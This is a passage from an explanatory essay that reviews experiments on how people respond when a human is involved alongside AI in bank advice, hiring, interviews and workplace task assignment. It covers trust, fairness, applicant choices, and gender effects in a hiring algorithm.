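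Customers followed the advice about as often when they had heard only of a banker as when they had heard of a banker and an AI together, which suggests that they didn't expect the pair to give better advice. In a follow-up experiment online, Yang and colleagues gave 87 people identical advice and told all of them that it was right about 70% of the time. People still followed it somewhat more often when a banker was involved, although beforehand they had expected a banker alone to be right less than 70% of the time. The difference seems to come from emotional trust, or how comfortable people felt relying on the adviser, and it mattered most to those who were unsure of their own decisions. The evidence for this is thin, because the researchers measured trust with two questions after people had already decided.

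The customers who heard about a banker also earned more. Yang and colleagues put the gain at 45%, but they calculated it from the logarithm of each payoff, which gives great weight to avoiding a total loss. If a default wiped out the whole €100, avoiding defaults in 8 of 100 decisions would count as a gain of about 45% but add only €8 to the average payoff.

### Reassurance when the advice is bad

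Customers gained because the advice was good. Suppose a banker's involvement persuades customers to follow the advice in 20 decisions where they would otherwise have gone against it. If the advice is right in 70% of those cases, they make 14 right decisions instead of 6. If it is right in only 40%, they make 8 instead of 12. Yang and colleagues also warn that a person in the loop can lead customers to rely on poor advice.

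The reassurance also doesn't depend on whether the banker checked anything. If a bank's advisers approved every AI recommendation unread, the bank could still tell customers that a banker had been involved, and they would probably follow the advice just as often. This kind of review could therefore be both cheap and profitable for the bank, and customers couldn't tell that the advisers hadn't read the recommendations.

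But a human adviser is not always reassuring. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes *Till Tech Do Us Part* (2025), in which Kormylo and colleagues offered people financial advice from an expert or an algorithm. When the adviser might betray them, people rejected the human expert's advice, and earned 20% less as a result, but they didn't reject the algorithm's. A salesperson on commission may therefore do better to point to the software, though a familiar savings bank may still benefit from putting a banker's name on its advice.

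Customers also have to believe that they are dealing with a person. The same introduction reports an experiment by Zhang and Narayandas (2025) at a meal delivery platform, where AI-suggested replies generally helped customer service staff. But customers who had already dealt with a chatbot became unhappy when they reached an employee who used AI, because the replies came so fast that they suspected they were talking to another chatbot.

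### What job seekers say they want

Job applicants have more at stake than most customers. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) measured how much applicants care about having a person involved. They showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems and asked which one in each pair they would rather have evaluate them. Each system's features varied at random, so the choices reveal how much each feature mattered.

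| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance that a job seeker chooses it |
|---|---|
| The AI makes suggestions and a person decides, instead of the AI deciding alone | 28.7 points |
| The AI screens applicants and a person decides among the rest, instead of the AI deciding alone | 25.7 points |
| The share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected falls from 30% to 10% | 28.5 points |
| A person reviews the case again after a rejection | 15.6 points |
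| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 points |
| Applicants receive a meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
| An independent auditor checks the system for bias | 6.8 points |

Putting a person in charge was worth about as much to job seekers as removing two thirds of the wrongful rejections.

Job seekers valued a second review about equally whether the error rate was 10% or 30%. They also valued having a person decide no more at 30% than at 10%, and if anything slightly less. If they wanted a person only because people can correct mistakes, a second review should have mattered more to them at the higher rate. A review that reversed half of all wrongful rejections would rescue 5 of every 100 qualified applicants at an error rate of 10%, and 15 at 30%.

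Wang and colleagues think applicants may value these procedures partly as a sign of respect. Another possibility, which the experiment cannot rule out, is that applicants expect a firm with a bad system to run bad reviews too. The experiment also used hypothetical employers and presented every feature as having no drawbacks, whereas a real appeal takes time and may fail.

The first two rows of the table suggest that applicants don't look closely at what the person does. A recruiter can see every application when the AI only makes suggestions, but nobody reads the ones the AI rejects when it screens first. Yet job seekers preferred the first arrangement by only three points, and the gap was no larger when the AI made more mistakes. A firm could win most of the goodwill that comes from human involvement without having anyone read the rejected applications.

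*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a survey of research on AI in recruitment, describes two studies in which applicants reacted better to an organisation when a manager reviewed an AI's decision to reject them.

### When the choice affects applicants' pay

People's preferences look weaker when money depends on them. In *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke (2026) asked 1,191 people in Britain to write a short job application and then choose whether to submit it. Those who applied won £16 if their application ranked first of four and nothing otherwise, while those who didn't received £4. Someone who cared only about average earnings would apply if they thought their chance of winning was more than one in four. Everyone made this choice four times, once each for evaluation by a person, by the language model GPT-4o, and by two combinations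 of them.

| Who scores the applications | Men who applied | Women who applied |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| A person who has seen GPT-4o's scores | 32.4% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o, after seeing a person's scores | 31.0% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o alone | 30.0% | 28.8% |

Fewer people applied when GPT-4o alone evaluated them. Leaving the final score to a person brought men's applications almost back to the original level. Women's applications recovered only about halfway, although the remaining shortfall could be due to chance. When GPT-4o had the final say, a person's advice did little to reassure women.

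Most of the fall came from people who had avoided a competition in an earlier task. The women in this group received better scores from GPT-4o than any other group did, but only 19% of them applied when GPT-4o was the only evaluator. A firm that surveyed only its applicants would miss the women who did not apply.

Applicants can also object to one feature of an algorithm rather than to algorithms in general. In the hiring experiment in *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms* (Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler, 2022), 744 people acted as workers and 754 as managers. The workers solved puzzles and counted zeros, then did a "job" that combined the two tasks. A manager or an algorithm then hired one worker from each pair, based on their gender and their scores on the first two tasks. Workers could choose which of the two made the decision, and they earned a bonus if they were hired.

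In the basic version, 47% of workers chose the algorithm. When they knew that it ignored gender, 59% did. Showing workers the exact formula made no clear difference (51% chose the algorithm). Workers who thought they had done well were more likely to choose it, and some seem to have picked whichever decision-maker they expected to favour their own gender. So what looks like a judgement about fairness may partly be a guess about which one is more likely to decide in their favour.

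Managers earned £2 if a randomly chosen hire was the better worker, yet only 34% delegated to the algorithm, which picked the better worker in 67% of pairs, compared with 56% for the managers. Seeing the formula didn't lead more of them to delegate either. As described earlier, learning how many good hires they had made raised delegation to 50%. Dargnies and colleagues found that the increase came from managers who gained by delegating, so the feedback did not make everyone trust the algorithm more.

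### An AI interviewer and a human decision

The largest field experiment seems to contradict these findings. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) studied about 70,000 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines. A recruitment firm randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, one with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Of those who could choose, 78% picked the AI.

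But applicants in all three groups knew that a human recruiter would review the interview and make the hiring decision. The experiment therefore shows that many people will let an AI interview them when a person makes the hiring decision. Wang and colleagues asked about the decision itself, so the two results are compatible.

Applicants who had an AI interviewer were about as satisfied as those who had a human one, though they found the conversation less natural. They were also less likely to report gender discrimination (3.3% compared with 6%). But 5% of applicants ended the AI interview because they didn't want to talk to AI. *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, an article from Jabarian's business school, Chicago Booth, suggests that applicants may have chosen the AI because it seemed more objective, asked more standardised questions, or was available at any hour. Those who chose it for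 its availability may not trust it any more than they trust a recruiter. After the study was finished, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm.

People may also be less willing to talk to an AI in other settings. Aka and Palikot (2025), in *Better Together*, studied a recruitment platform where 75% of the candidates invited to an AI interview never completed it. A firm that uses AI interviews can therefore lose most of its candidates before anyone has judged them. This doesn't show that the AI put them off, because some would have skipped an interview with a person too, and the pattern of who finished was consistent with how keenly people were looking for work.

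Letting applicants choose between a human and an AI interviewer can hurt some of them, even though it seems fair. In the Philippine experiment, applicants with lower test scores were more likely to choose the AI. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* uses a model based on the same experiment to examine what happens once employers notice such patterns. In the model, if employers treat the choice as a clue to ability, strong applicants gain, and weak ones do worse than if the firm had assigned interviewers at random. This holds even when applicants know that employers are doing so. A firm could avoid this effect by hiding the choice from whoever makes the hiring decision, although a recruiter who reads the transcript might guess it.

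### Employees and the kind of task

Employees' opinion of a firm's algorithms seems to depend on what the algorithms decide. *Understanding Perception of Algorithmic Decisions* (Lee, 2018, reported by Dargnies and colleagues) found that people thought hiring decisions were fairer when a person made them. *When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020, summarised by Irlenbusch and colleagues) suggests this is because people think an algorithm reduces them to numbers and ignores their circumstances. Adding a person made the process seem fairer only if that person remained the default decision-maker.

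At an Alibaba warehouse, however, Bai and colleagues (2022) found that workers thought it fairer when an algorithm assigned their tasks.

The most likely explanation is that the tasks differ. Warehouse workers can count the items on their lists, and may suspect a supervisor of giving shorter lists to friends, which an algorithm wouldn't do. Assigning the lists also requires little understanding of a worker's character. By contrast, someone who wants a promotion may hope the boss will remember how patiently they trained two new colleagues, which no database records. Dargnies and colleagues cite supporting research by Castelo and colleagues (2019), who found that people trusted and used algorithms more for tasks that seemed objective.

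Whether people prefer an algorithm also depends on whom it would replace and on how well they themselves perform. Irlenbusch and colleagues describe a study by Pethig and Kroenung (2023) in which women's preference for an algorithm grew when the alternative was a man. They also describe a study by Fumagalli and colleagues (2022), which suggests that strong performers may prefer an algorithm because it seems to reward merit, while weaker performers may prefer a recruiter who might consider their personal qualities.

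In the supermarket, then, staff might welcome an algorithm that shares out the Saturday shifts but resent one that chooses the next assistant manager. Shift assignments would still have to allow for personal circumstances. If the algorithm gave a single father the closing shift every week because it had no information about his children, he would not think the rota fair, even if everyone worked the same number of shifts.

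Staff also compare an algorithm's recommendations with what they see around them. The *Introduction to the Special Issue* describes *Algorithm Aversion* (2023), Liu and colleagues' field study of a ride-hailing platform that advised drivers where to look for passengers. Drivers were less likely to follow the advice when it contradicted their own experience of that place at that time of day, or when other drivers were doing something else.

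Some of this may be good judgement, because a driver who has waited outside the same station every Friday knows something about demand there. But a few bad evenings are weak evidence that the advice is wrong. Ignoring the advice could also spread, since each driver who ignores it gives others a reason to do the same. The platform might persuade drivers more easily by showing them what people who followed the advice had earned.

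Another way to get people to use an algorithm is to let them change its output a little. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect forecast if they could adjust it. According to Wang and colleagues, this held even when the permitted adjustment was too small to improve the forecast much. People seem to want some control, but giving them more of it does little to increase their willingness to use the algorithm.

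The chain could let the manager change the system's bread order by up to five loaves. She might then accept a system she would otherwise have ignored, and her changes could never make an order more than five loaves worse. But a limit tight enough to make her changes harmless would also stop her from using most of what she knows and the system doesn't. She couldn't, for example, add the 40 loaves she wanted for the sports day.

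### Whether the results are fair

None of these opinions shows who gets hired. The experiment by Dargnies and colleagues does, because the researchers knew which worker in each pair was better at the job. Women did slightly better at it than men with the same scores on the first two tasks, so the algorithm deducted about a third of a point from every man's predicted score:

predicted score = 0.33 × puzzles + 0.39 × counting − 0.34 (if male) + 2.6

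For example, a man who got 5 puzzles and 6 counting exercises right has a predicted score of 6.25, while a woman who got 4 and 6 right has 6.26, so the algorithm hires her. Without the deduction, it would have hired him. Most pairs in the experiment had similar scores, so this small deduction decided the outcome for a great many of them.

| Who hires | Share of hires who are women | Share of pairs in which the better worker is hired |
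|---|---|---|
| The algorithm | 84.9% | 66.9% |
| Managers | 56.1% | 55.9% |
| Each decides half of the pairs, chosen at random (calculated) | 70.5% | 61.4% |
| Someone who always picks the better worker | 62.6% | 100% |

The workers had wrongly expected managers to hire mostly men. The managers came much closer than the algorithm to the right share of women, but they picked the better worker less often. Splitting the pairs between them would bring the share of women closer to 62.6% but also lower the number of good hires. The algorithm's accuracy is little comfort to a man who loses a job because of a deduction that applies to all men. That may be why workers preferred an algorithm that ignored gender, though they didn't know which gender the deduction would favour.

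The managers in this experiment did not review the algorithm's choices, so the experiment doesn't show whether a person would correct a biased recommendation. Irlenbusch and colleagues describe research by Avery and colleagues (2024) in which an AI's scores corrected a human bias instead. Human evaluators gave women lower scores than men when they could see the applicants' names, but not when the names were hidden. The gap closed when evaluators saw the AI's scores, even with the names visible.

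This is good if the AI is fair, but evaluators will probably move towards a biased AI's scores too. Irlenbusch and colleagues also cite a study by Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022) in which algorithmic recommendations influenced recruiters more than the recruiters admitted. Reviewers can also add their own bias, like the Chinese loan officers who seem to have favoured borrowers from their own province. Retraining the algorithm on their decisions could pass that bias on to it.

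Job seekers valued having a person decide more than any other feature and valued the audit least, yet an audit can reveal bias that even a careful reviewer would struggle to notice one case at a time. Suppose a firm's AI wrongly rejects 30% of qualified women and 20% of qualified men. A recruiter who reviews ten qualified applicants of each sex can expect to find three wrongly rejected women and two wrongly rejected men, a difference that looks like chance. An audit of a thousand of each would find about 300 and 200, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

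An auditor needs to know which of the rejected applicants were qualified, and firms rarely find out. The firm could interview a random sample of the applicants the AI rejected, without telling the interviewers what the AI had recommended. That would also give a few wrongly rejected applicants a second chance, but the others would still need someone with the power to reopen their cases.
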